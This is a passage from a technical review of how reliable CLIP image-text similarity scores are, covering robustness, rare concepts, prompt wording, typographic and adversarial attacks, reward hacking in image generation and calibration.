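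The large gains are on tests whose foils resemble those used in training. NegCLIP improves by 34 points on ARO, which also swaps and shuffles words, but by only 6 on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that earlier work had greatly overestimated such improvements. Kargi and colleagues note that several of the benchmarks take images from COCO or a related collection, so some of the gains may come from familiar images.

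CS-CLIP's gain on half-truths could have similar causes, since its training foils also came from Qwen. Kargi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with foils from another language model, Mistral, and with images from CC3M. They included FSC-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained further on CC3M.

| Model | COCO, Qwen foils | COCO, Mistral foils | CC3M, Qwen foils |
|---|---|---|---|
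| CLIP | 34.0% | 28.6% | 36.1% |
| NegCLIP | 53.8% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| FSC-CLIP | 61.3% | 54.0% | 67.5% |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4% | 67.2% | 66.2% |

CS-CLIP keeps most of its lead over CLIP in the two new tests. The lead is 42 points in the original test, 39 with Mistral's foils and 30 on CC3M. But its accuracy on relations falls from 79.2% to about 63% in both new tests. Training on Mistral's foils instead gave lower accuracy in all three tests, even the one with Mistral's foils, so foil quality seems to matter more than whether the training and test foils come from the same model.

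FSC-CLIP's narrow lead on CC3M is limited evidence that it detects false details better, because a model can also do well on half-truths by giving short texts higher scores, whether or not the added detail is true. FSC-CLIP scored the short description above both the half-truth and the correct longer text in 41% of the CC3M comparisons, compared with 24% for CS-CLIP. CS-CLIP put all three texts in the right order 42.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for FSC-CLIP.

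Kargi and colleagues blame half-truth errors on training with whole captions, which gives a model little feedback on individual details. Their experiments suggest that the lack of suitable foils matters more. Ordinary further training on COCO gave 43.8% accuracy, and adding caption parts without foils raised it only to 46.0%. Adding foils for those parts raised it to 76.2%. Foils for whole captions worked nearly as well, at about 75% overall, and did slightly better than CS-CLIP on relations. The training foils didn't have to be very accurate. In a sample of 1,000, a model labelled 24.6% as true of their images, though this estimate is rough because its labels for relations often differed from people's.

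Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on hard negatives generalise poorly to new combinations. Their alternative, ABE-CLIP, needs no extra training. It adjusts the word embeddings so that each object is closer to its own attribute, compares each word with the image patches that fit it best, and combines the average of these scores with CLIP's usual cosine similarity. They report that it matches attributes to objects better than some of the trained models do. However, a search engine using it would have to store embeddings for many patches of every image instead of one for the whole image.

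Further training also makes CLIP worse at some tasks it used to do well. CS-CLIP's average accuracy on seven classification tests was 59.9%, compared with 63.6% for the original CLIP. Accuracy fell only slightly on ordinary ImageNet photos, from 60.2% to 58.9%, but dropped from 46.4% to 38.0% on sketches of ImageNet's categories. Someone who adopts CS-CLIP to catch wrong details may therefore get less reliable scores for drawings.

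## What happens on images unlike the training data?

CLIP's reputation for coping with unfamiliar images dates from 2021, when Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101, a network trained only on ImageNet's labelled photos. The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet itself. CLIP did much better on collections that show the same categories in other ways:

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
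|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2: new photos, collected like the originals | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet: objects at odd angles and in odd places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-R: paintings, patterns and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-A: photos that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because ImageNet-A consists of photos chosen for fooling a network very similar to the one compared with CLIP. But CLIP also had a large lead on sketches, which were not chosen this way.

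The lead depended on using CLIP without adapting it to ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's image embeddings using ImageNet's labelled photos, accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet but fell by 2.8 points on ImageNet Sketch and 4.7 on ImageNet-R.

The same paper contains much worse results for other kinds of images. On 27 datasets, Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a simple classifier that used a ResNet-50's image features and had learned from labelled examples of each task. CLIP, which had only the category names, won on 16 datasets, but some of its losses were large. The table also shows what happened when CLIP's image embeddings got labelled examples too, in a comparison with the best ImageNet model of the time:

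| Task | CLIP with category names, compared with the simple classifier | CLIP's embeddings with labelled examples, compared with the best ImageNet model |
|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images (EuroSAT) | −37.1 points | +0.9 |
| Distance to the nearest car (KITTI) | −34.0 | +2.3 |
| Tumours in lymph node slides (PatchCamelyon) | −19.5 | −1.2 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | −18.4 | +14.7 |
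| Counting objects in generated scenes (CLEVRCounts) | −18.2 | −2.4 |
| Satellite scenes (RESISC45) | −11.9 | +5.1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | −10.0 | +0.6 |

The second column of results suggests that CLIP's main problem with satellite images and traffic signs is connecting them with the right words, rather than encoding them. Its embeddings separate the satellite images about as well as the best ImageNet model's features do, and the traffic signs much better. On EuroSAT, a classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings needed only one labelled example per category to do better than matching images to the category names. The similarity score depends entirely on the connection between images and words, so this weakness makes it less reliable.

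The wording of the text prompt accounts for some of the losses. Radford and colleagues found that writing "a satellite photo of a {label}" helped on satellite images, and the figures above already include such improvements. They also doubt that classifying tumour slides without examples is a fair test, since most people couldn't do it either.

### Does the robustness come from the training data?

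A more accurate model usually does better on unusual images too, so researchers compare models at equal ImageNet accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy a model gains over what its ImageNet accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on the unusual images − accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model that is equally good on ImageNet

With the ResNet-101 as the yardstick, CLIP's effective robustness on sketches is 60.2 − 25.2 = 35 points. (Researchers normally take the expected accuracy from a line fitted to many ImageNet models.)

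*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness on images unlike its training data. These were the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, learning from captions, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photos. They then used CLIP's method to train one model on the photos and this text, and trained another on the same photos with ordinary category labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder made the caption model more accurate but no more robust. However, the best version trained from scratch was still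 weak, classifying 31.5% of ImageNet photos and 2.7% of sketches correctly, so the test doesn't rule out that captions help at a larger scale.

A second experiment kept the varied images but removed nearly all the language. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had learned from 15 million Flickr photos without their captions. They then trained it to classify the 1.7 million of those photos whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual images. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million photos and their captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two were about equally robust, and both were more robust than ImageNet-trained models of similar accuracy.

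Varying the prompts in more than a hundred ways made no real difference to effective robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet photos. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kinds of images in the training data. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into categories.

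### Near-copies or familiar styles?

Web data could help by containing near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches. They measured similarity by the cosine between CLIP image embeddings. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those whose closest training image had a cosine of 0.38.

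They then removed the 8.3 million training images, out of about 200 million, that were more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet photo was. A CLIP model trained on the rest classified 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with similar ImageNet accuracy would get about 14%, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

But the remaining data still contained many sketches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs and kept sketches of other animals. A year later, much the same team published *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the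 earlier study's reduced training set, or more than 11 million images, were renditions.

They used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million images with practically no renditions, and compared it with other sets of the same size:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
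| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A CLIP model trained only on photographs is less than half as accurate on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, as one trained on the same number of random images, although it does slightly better on photographs. The ratio between the two models' accuracies on renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the result to hold for larger datasets, but the dataset OpenAI used to train CLIP is seven times the size of their largest.

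The two studies are consistent if CLIP needs training examples of the style, but not of the same object in that style. Photographs do help a little, since models trained on more of them needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy.

CLIP's good results on sketches are a poor guide to its performance on other unusual images, because the web is full of sketches and paintings, which are unusual only compared with ImageNet. The MNIST digits are a better test of a new style because CLIP's training data contained almost nothing like them, and CLIP did badly on them.

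### Rare subjects

An image can have a familiar style but show something rare in CLIP's training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) took 4,029 concepts, mostly category names and nouns from captions, from 27 test datasets and counted how often each occurred in public training sets of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture.

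CLIP's accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training pairs)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points to CLIP's accuracy. Suppose CLIP recognises a concept 40% of the time after 1,000 examples and 50% of the time after 10,000. It would need 100,000 examples to reach 60% and a million to reach 70%. The phrase "exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this pattern.

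The trend also appeared in image search, across several model sizes, and in models trained entirely on generated images and captions. It persisted when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, although overall accuracy fell a lot.

These are still correlations, and the plots show averages over groups of concepts, so they are weak evidence about any single concept. Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A wormsnake, for example, is rare on the web but also looks like many other snakes. The trend is better evidence that CLIP will do badly on rare things in general than that adding a certain number of photos would fix a particular failure.

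To test models directly on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of the 290 concepts that appeared least often across the training sets, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap seemed to narrow among larger models, where each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

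More web data may not change which concepts are rare. Concept counts in the four main training sets correlated with one another at between 0.63 and 0.97, even though their makers had collected and filtered the data very differently. A CLIP model trained on another web collection will therefore probably be weak on many of the same subjects.

### Misleading backgrounds and unusual poses

Common animals can be hard to recognise against unusual backgrounds. CounterAnimal, a 2024 test made for CLIP models, uses photos of 45 kinds of animals from the nature app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part shows each animal in its typical habitat and the other shows it against an unusual background, such as a polar bear on grass. If CLIP partly relies on snow to recognise polar bears, it should do worse on the second part.

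*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports gaps of more than 5 points for every CLIP model from the original test. The paper also checks whether the background causes the gaps by separating the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. For two of the models, the gaps remained at around 10 and 6 points, so something other than the background must make the lower-scoring photos harder.

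*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks groups of related pixels and measures how the model's prediction changes. The results suggest that CLIP's drop on CounterAnimal may come partly from differences in viewpoint and size, and from confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear on grass may also be further from the camera. So CounterAnimal shows that CLIP does worse on these photos, but not how much of the drop comes from the background. The paper introduces another test, COVAR, which varies these factors for each category, and uses it on 18 versions of CLIP.

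A broader comparison also casts doubt on the idea that backgrounds are a special weakness of CLIP. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 CLIP models with 127 models that had no image-text training. It used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's test photos by what is unusual about them, and checked whether each model did better or worse on each kind of unusual photo than its overall accuracy would predict.

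CLIP models held up better than the other models when an object had an unusual size, colour, shape or texture, or was an unusual subtype of its category. They were about as sensitive to backgrounds as the other models, and did worse than them with unusual poses and with objects only partly in view. The weakness with poses fits the viewpoint explanation for CounterAnimal. Of the ten factors, partial view is the closest to occlusion, and lighting wasn't included.

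Performance also depended on the training data. Models trained on LAION performed better on unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data performed better on unusual backgrounds and poses. A developer therefore has to know which kinds of variation to expect before choosing a model.

Tu and colleagues also tested images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. CLIP models classified these by shape more often than the other models did. This preference might help with sketches, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture. Tu and colleagues suspect that it comes from training with image-text pairs. If so, the CLIP model trained only on photographs should have it too, and because that model did badly on renditions, the preference can't be enough without drawings in the training data.

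### From accuracy to the score

All the results so far count how often the correct label scores highest. A detector instead compares each pair's score with a threshold. On unfamiliar images, it can reject correct pairs because their scores fall below the threshold, or accept wrong pairs because their scores stay above it.

Dayani, Benishu and Benaim (2025), in *MV-RAG*, tested a system that generates views of an object from several sides. They used 196 mostly rare objects, such as uncommon dog breeds and old cars. They gave up on grading the output by CLIP's similarity between the images and the object's name because CLIP often assigned low scores to correct pairs.

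To show this, they scored real photos of four objects against each object's full name and against a general word:

| Full name | Score with the full name | Score with "dog" or "car" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airedale Terrier dog | 89.5 | 64.2 | 25.3 |
| American Hairless Terrier dog | 83.1 | 64.6 | 18.5 |
| Bucovina Shepherd Dog | 63.6 | 63.4 | 0.2 |
| BMW 319 automobile car | 66.3 | 65.1 | 1.2 |

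The numbers look like CLIPScores multiplied by 100. If so, the cosine similarity between the image and the full name is about 0.36 for the Airedale and 0.25 for the Bucovina Shepherd. A cosine threshold of 0.30 would accept the correct name for both terriers and reject it for the other two objects. At k = 100, a softmax over the two texts would give "Airedale Terrier dog" a probability above 99.9%, but "Bucovina Shepherd Dog" only 52%. Four objects are too few to estimate how common such differences are.

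CLIP's training should produce high scores for rare names that fit the image, because the ideal score reflects how much more often a text occurs with the image than overall, and a rare name is very uncommon overall. Suppose the breed's name occurs in one caption in 10 million overall and in one caption in 100 for photos of that breed. The ratio is then 100,000. If "dog" occurs in 1% of all captions and 50% of captions for those photos, its ratio is only 50. At k = 100, the breed name's cosine should be about 0.076 higher than that of "dog". The measured difference was less than 0.001, so CLIP hasn't learned what the name adds.

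Subtracting an image's baseline, which corrected the sketch and the floor plan in the earlier invented example, wouldn't solve this problem. The word "dog" scores about 64 for all three breeds, so the Bucovina photos don't seem to score low in general. Shifting all their scores equally would still leave the full name level with "dog".

### Wrong images with high scores

Dayani and colleagues also show three cases in which a wrong image from MVDream, a generator that works from the text alone, outscored the real photograph. In one case, the photo scored 62.3 and the MVDream image 79.0. In another, the photo scored 53.1 and the MVDream image 58.4. In the first case, a detector with a threshold of 70 would reject the photo and accept the wrong image, while a threshold of 60 would accept both images.

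The researchers picked these cases as examples of failure, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen. Generated images may also be especially likely to mislead CLIP. Dayani and colleagues suspect that generators like MVDream learn to produce images that suit CLIP's features, including its mistaken associations. The danger is therefore clearest for people who use CLIP to grade image generators, while an ordinary photo of the wrong dog might not score as high.

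Thirty people rated the new system's images much higher than MVDream's. They scored images of eight objects from 1 to 5 for realism and for how well they matched the object. MVDream's images averaged just under 2 on both questions, while the new system's averaged more than 4.

CLIP's scores also ranked photos of rare objects poorly. Dayani and colleagues mixed photos of their rare objects with COCO photos and searched for each object by its description. On average, 54% of CLIP's top five results were correct, compared with 79% for SigLIP. BM25, an old method that only matches words, reached 85% by comparing the descriptions with captions of the photos. SigLIP's result suggests a newer encoder can make rare objects much easier to find. But the test only measured ranking, so it doesn't show whether a single threshold on SigLIP's scores would work for both rare and familiar objects.

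Wrong image-text pairs can get high scores for simpler reasons. *From What to How* (2025) traces CLIP's predictions to individual components of the network and finds more than 220 cases in which a component responds to the wrong thing. Some come from words with more than one meaning, such as "crane" (a bird or a machine). Others come from compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, or objects that often appear next to the correct object.

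The paper then measures how well scores separate images of a category from these misleading ones. CLIP did better than ordinary classifiers when the problem was a misleading visual cue, but much worse when it was an ambiguous word or writing in the image. Larger versions of CLIP did better. More detailed prompts usually helped too, so someone building a detector for the bird should at least specify that a crane is a type of bird.

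### ASCII art

Pictures made of typed characters look very different from photographs. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had language models draw objects from 752 categories in this style, converted the drawings into images, and tested whether the CLIP embeddings of two drawings of the same thing had a higher cosine similarity than those of drawings of different things. The AUROC was about 56%, barely better than guessing.

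The drawings may be partly responsible for the poor results. Luo and colleagues got an AUROC of 83% when they kept only categories whose drawings CLIP already rated as similar to each other, but that selection makes the task easier. They attribute the problem to the quality of the drawings in one place and to CLIP in another. In a separate test with drawings from a public ASCII art website, GPT-4o chose the right category out of four 82% of the time, so a model can recognise good ASCII art.

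The test also compares images with images, so it can't show how CLIP would score a drawing against a caption. A cosine threshold for image pairs is unreliable even with ordinary photos. A developer who expects ASCII art, tumour slides or satellite images would have to collect right and wrong captions for them and compare their scores before choosing a threshold.

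## What moves the score when the match itself has not changed?

A threshold can fail on ordinary photos too, because the score depends on things unrelated to whether the caption fits, some as minor as the first few words of the text.

### Wording and length of the text

The template "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Radford and colleagues gained another 3.5 points by writing each category name into 80 different templates and averaging the text embeddings. Averaging made a difference because different wordings produce different embeddings for the same category.

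Averaging also raises the cosines. The average of several arrows that point in slightly different directions is shorter than the arrows, and the cosine formula divides by that length. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.28 with each of the 80 texts, and the texts have cosines of 0.9 with one another. The average has a length of about 0.95, so its cosine with the photo is 0.28/0.95, or 0.295. A threshold chosen for a single template is therefore slightly too low for the average.

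A caption's length can change its score even when the caption doesn't fit the image. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compares one image of random noise with 400 artificial captions and finds that CLIP's cosine similarity shifts with caption length. CLIP takes the text embedding from the last *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the paper attributes the shift to how the preceding text influences that token. Since this shift depends on the caption, subtracting the caption's baseline should remove much of it.

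CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or three to four sentences, and SigLIP's accepts 64. If a program cuts longer text to fit, a false statement in the sixth sentence can't lower the score. COCO captions average 13.5 tokens, but the detailed descriptions in the DOCCI collection average 141.5, which exceeds both limits.

Position matters even within the limit. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) searched for images using the first two sentences of DOCCI descriptions, about 47 tokens on average. Adding copies of "This is a photo." before those sentences made the search less accurate for all four models they tested. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 got much worse after only one or two copies. Shifting every image's score by the same amount can't change which image ranks first, so the extra words must also have weakened the parts of the embedding that distinguish one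 image from another.

Swapping the two sentences also hurt all four models, and SigLIP 2 lost the most, 8.5 points. Lavoie and colleagues blame the training data, which consists mostly of images with one-sentence captions. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on long captions, has the same weakness. This is because long captions usually open with a summary that is enough to identify the image. Leaving out that summary during training and sampling from the other sentences made the model less sensitive to sentence order and improved search with both long and short texts.

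For grading captions, *SPECS* (2025) finds that CLIPScore agrees reasonably well with people below 60 tokens, and recommends its own metric for anything longer.

### Cropping, resolution and compression

CLIP's standard software shrinks a photo until its shorter side is 224 pixels (336 for one version) and keeps the central square. A landscape photo with sides in the ratio 3:2 loses a third of its width. If a dog is standing at the left edge, a caption that mentions it is correct, but the crop removes the dog before the image reaches the network. Shrinking also removes small details. In a landscape photo 4,000 pixels high, a sign 100 pixels tall ends up less than 6 pixels tall.

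*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much fine detail matters. It compares defences against manipulated images, including a low-pass filter, which blurs an image slightly. On unmanipulated photos, the filter lowered CLIP's accuracy from 65.2% to 54.0% for car models and from 63.9% to 58.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy barely changed on STL10, which has only ten broad categories, going from 97.5% to 96.9%, and it rose slightly on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

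Heavy JPEG compression also removes fine detail, so it probably follows the same pattern. These figures are accuracies, so they don't measure how far the cosines moved. A developer can measure that by scoring the same pairs after several crops and compression settings. If a pair's score is only 0.01 above the threshold and moves by 0.02 in this test, whether the pair passes can depend on how the image was cropped or compressed, even though the caption is the same.

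### Writing inside the picture

Text written on an object can affect CLIP's classification more than the object itself. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object with a handwritten label as whatever the label named. Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. The same paper cites the SCAM benchmark, in which text in the image lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average.

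CLIP's training makes this behaviour likely. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a product or the title on a poster, so reading those words helps the model find the right caption.

The versions of CLIP in these studies divide an image into patches. An extra vector, the *class token*, collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the image embedding. It collects this information through *attention heads*, small components that each compute how much weight to give every patch.

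In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of writing in images to a few of these heads. They put wrong category names on ImageNet photos and trained simple classifiers to recover the object and the word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. At the last layer, the classifiers recovered the word more than 99% of the time. They also added text to 10,000 photos and measured how much of each head's attention fell on it. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network.

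To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed how much attention the heads paid to the patches. One example was a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it. The model gave "banana" 96.8% and "firearm" 3.2% when the heads attended to the patches, but it gave "firearm" 75.4% when their attention was turned away. If k was 100, the cosine for "firearm" went from 0.034 below the cosine for "banana" to 0.011 above it.

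Text in an image can affect these heads even when nobody is attacking the model. In one model, the head with the strongest preference for text also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet photos.

Switching off the reading heads, which made up at most 10.1% of all heads, raised accuracy on ImageNet photos with added words by up to 22 points. Accuracy on the unaltered photos fell by less than one point. In a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin cancer, added text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the same method restored up to 19.3 points.

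Finding the heads this way requires labelled images, but *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't. It trains a second network to break each head's output into many features, then collects the images that activate each feature most strongly. If those images are all Siamese cats, the feature probably represents an object, but if they have nothing in common except some writing, the head is probably responding to text. The *clarity score* is the average cosine between the images' embeddings, and the method suppresses heads with low scores. A second measure, *text attribution*, estimates how much the patches with text contribute to a feature. It uses images with added text, but no object labels.

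The table gives the accuracy in naming the object, averaged over five CLIP models:

| Method | Ordinary photos (ImageNet-100) | Mixed real and artificial attacks (RTA-100) | Objects with sticky notes (Disentangling) | Generated signs, labels and watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
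| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, on the sticky-note photos. That collection has fewer than 200 images, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39.4 to 54.4 points. Which heads are suppressed matters, because suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads made three of the five models worse on average at naming objects in photos with added text.

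Using the clarity score lowers performance on ordinary photos by one point on average, but by 3.3 points on the largest model. Suppressing a head only when it is unusually active for the current image reduces that loss to 0.4 points. However, Liu and colleagues set the activity threshold using images with added text, so a developer using this variant needs some example attacks.

The suppressed heads seem to respond to the shape of writing rather than its meaning, since testing with scrambled letters identifies nearly the same heads in the smallest model. Changing the words or the font is therefore unlikely to defeat the method, but strongly warped or very faint text might. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to bypass the method or measure how much of their reading ability the models lose. The writing in screenshots, memes and shop signs is part of what a caption should match,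 so a detector that can't read may reject correct captions.

### Small deliberate changes to the pixels

Someone can also change an image's embedding without adding anything visible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose changing any one of them by the smallest step in an ordinary image file moves the cosine by one millionth. If every value changes by one step at random, most of the effects cancel, and the cosine typically moves by about 0.0004. If every change pushes the cosine in the same direction, it moves by 0.15, which is about the estimated difference in cosine between a correct caption and a random one.

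Real networks don't add up effects this neatly, but the example shows why a deliberate change can have a much larger effect than harmless noise of the same size. Images deliberately altered in this way are called *adversarial examples*.

Wang and colleagues tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on 16 classification datasets, using a standard attack that changes each colour value in an image by at most the smallest possible step. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 1.0%.

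One remedy is to train the model further on adversarial examples, but Wang and colleagues note that this takes a lot of data and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Much recent work therefore leaves the trained model alone and corrects images as they arrive. TTC (2025) adds a small counter-change that moves an image away from its current embedding. R-TPT (2025) adjusts the prompts to each image and combines several views of it. Backdoor as Probe (BaP) edits one layer so that adversarial examples produce a strong, recognisable signal, then corrects only the images whose signal exceeds a threshold.

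| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on adversarial examples | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 34 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 31 ms |

R-TPT loses almost no accuracy on ordinary images but takes about 50 times as long as plain CLIP. BaP loses 2.5 points but is much faster than R-TPT, especially on ordinary images, where it usually skips the correction and takes about 4 ms.

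The 52.3% is easy to overrate, partly because it includes a dataset of tumour slides with only two categories, where BaP's 52.8% is close to guessing. Larger changes and a stronger attack reduced BaP's accuracy to 35.3% on general objects and 8.2% on scenes, compared with 28.4% and 26.4% for R-TPT. When the attack was also designed to keep BaP's warning signal low, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%. That attack didn't account for the correction step, so one that did might succeed more often.

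The value of a defence depends on who supplies the images. Someone sorting their own holiday photos would lose some accuracy and gain nothing from it. But a website that screens uploads has some users with a reason to fool the detector, and an undefended CLIP score gives the site almost no protection against a user who knows how to do that.

### Optimising an image to raise its score

Something similar can happen without a deliberate attack. Developers often use the score as a *reward*, a number that a program is designed to increase, for instance by adjusting an image generator. The program keeps any change that raises the score, even when the increase comes from a mistake by the scorer.

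Picking the highest-scoring of many images can raise the score much more than it improves the match. Suppose differences in how well the images match the prompt give their cosine similarities a standard deviation of 0.01, and everything else that affects the score independently contributes a standard deviation of 0.02. If both follow bell curves, the highest of 1,000 scores will be about 0.072 above the average, but only about 0.014 of that will come from a better match. Changing the pixels directly to raise the score can make the imbalance worse, because the score can often keep rising after the image contains everything the prompt asks for and the match can't improve.

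*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines *reward hacking* as optimising an imperfect substitute for a goal in a way that worsens performance on the real goal. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to add sunglasses to a portrait by maximising the CLIP score between the image and the request. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A second method, which relied on the image generator's own response to the text, added sunglasses but scored only 0.271. A detector with a threshold of 0.30 would accept the portrait without sunglasses and reject the one with them.

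This example is a single portrait, and optimising the score doesn't always fail. Across 300 facial edits, the optimised images also scored best on ImageReward, the BLIP-based preference score, although not on HPSv2, another preference score. But ImageReward has the same problem when it is optimised. When Zhou and colleagues optimised it with the strongest setting, it hardly rose further, while CLIPScore, HPSv2 and a score for visual appeal all got worse. Those results are averages over only three image-prompt pairs.

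*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal et al., 2021) compared two ways of steering an image generator. *CLIP guidance* shifts the image at every step to increase the dot product between its CLIP embedding and the caption's. *Classifier-free guidance* exaggerates the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the caption, and uses no CLIP score. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score more, but people preferred the images from classifier-free guidance, both for realism and for how well they matched the caption.

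*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method, which optimised CLIPScore, also achieved the highest VQAScore with all three generators tested. VQAScore comes from a different model and is unlikely to share all of CLIP's mistakes, so the match between image and text probably did improve. Checking the result with a second scorer is a sensible precaution for anyone who optimises the first.

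Reinforcement learning agents can also exploit the score. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards a simulated humanoid with the cosine similarity between its current image and a description of the task. This reward was enough for the humanoid to learn most of the tasks tried, but the hardest ones required the largest public CLIP model.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) finds that such scores often reward behaviour that doesn't follow the instructions. In experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, simulated rewards with this fault slowed learning considerably. The program did worse than with no reward for following instructions, because it could collect rewards for later steps without completing earlier ones. For training, a high threshold that misses some successes may therefore be safer than a low one that rewards failures.

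## Can the score be turned into a reliable probability?

A probability is easier to act on than a cosine similarity of 0.28. A softmax turns the scores for a list of labels into probabilities, but these only indicate which label fits the image best, not whether any of them matches it. If the list has only one label, that label gets 100% for any image.

Suppose CLIP scores a photo of a husky, with k = 100:

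| Label | Cosine | Share without "husky" on the list | Share with "husky" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wolf" | 0.27 | 99.3% | 26.8% |
| "cat" | 0.22 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "husky" | 0.28 | – | 73.0% |

Adding the label "husky" lowers the share for "wolf" from 99.3% to 26.8%, although the cosine for "wolf" stays at 0.27. Adding many labels that fit badly can also lower a label's share. A label with a cosine of 0.28 gets 99.97% when there is one other label at 0.20, but 75% when there are 999 others at 0.20.

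The top label's share is called the *softmax confidence*. It can be a good estimate of the chance that the top label is right, provided the right label is on the list. Most research on CLIP's probabilities assumes the right label is on the list.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images it labels with 70% confidence, 70% should have the correct label. To check this, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. In the resulting *reliability diagram*, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

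The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Take 100 invented predictions in three bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
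|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 45 | 90% | 5 points |
| 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
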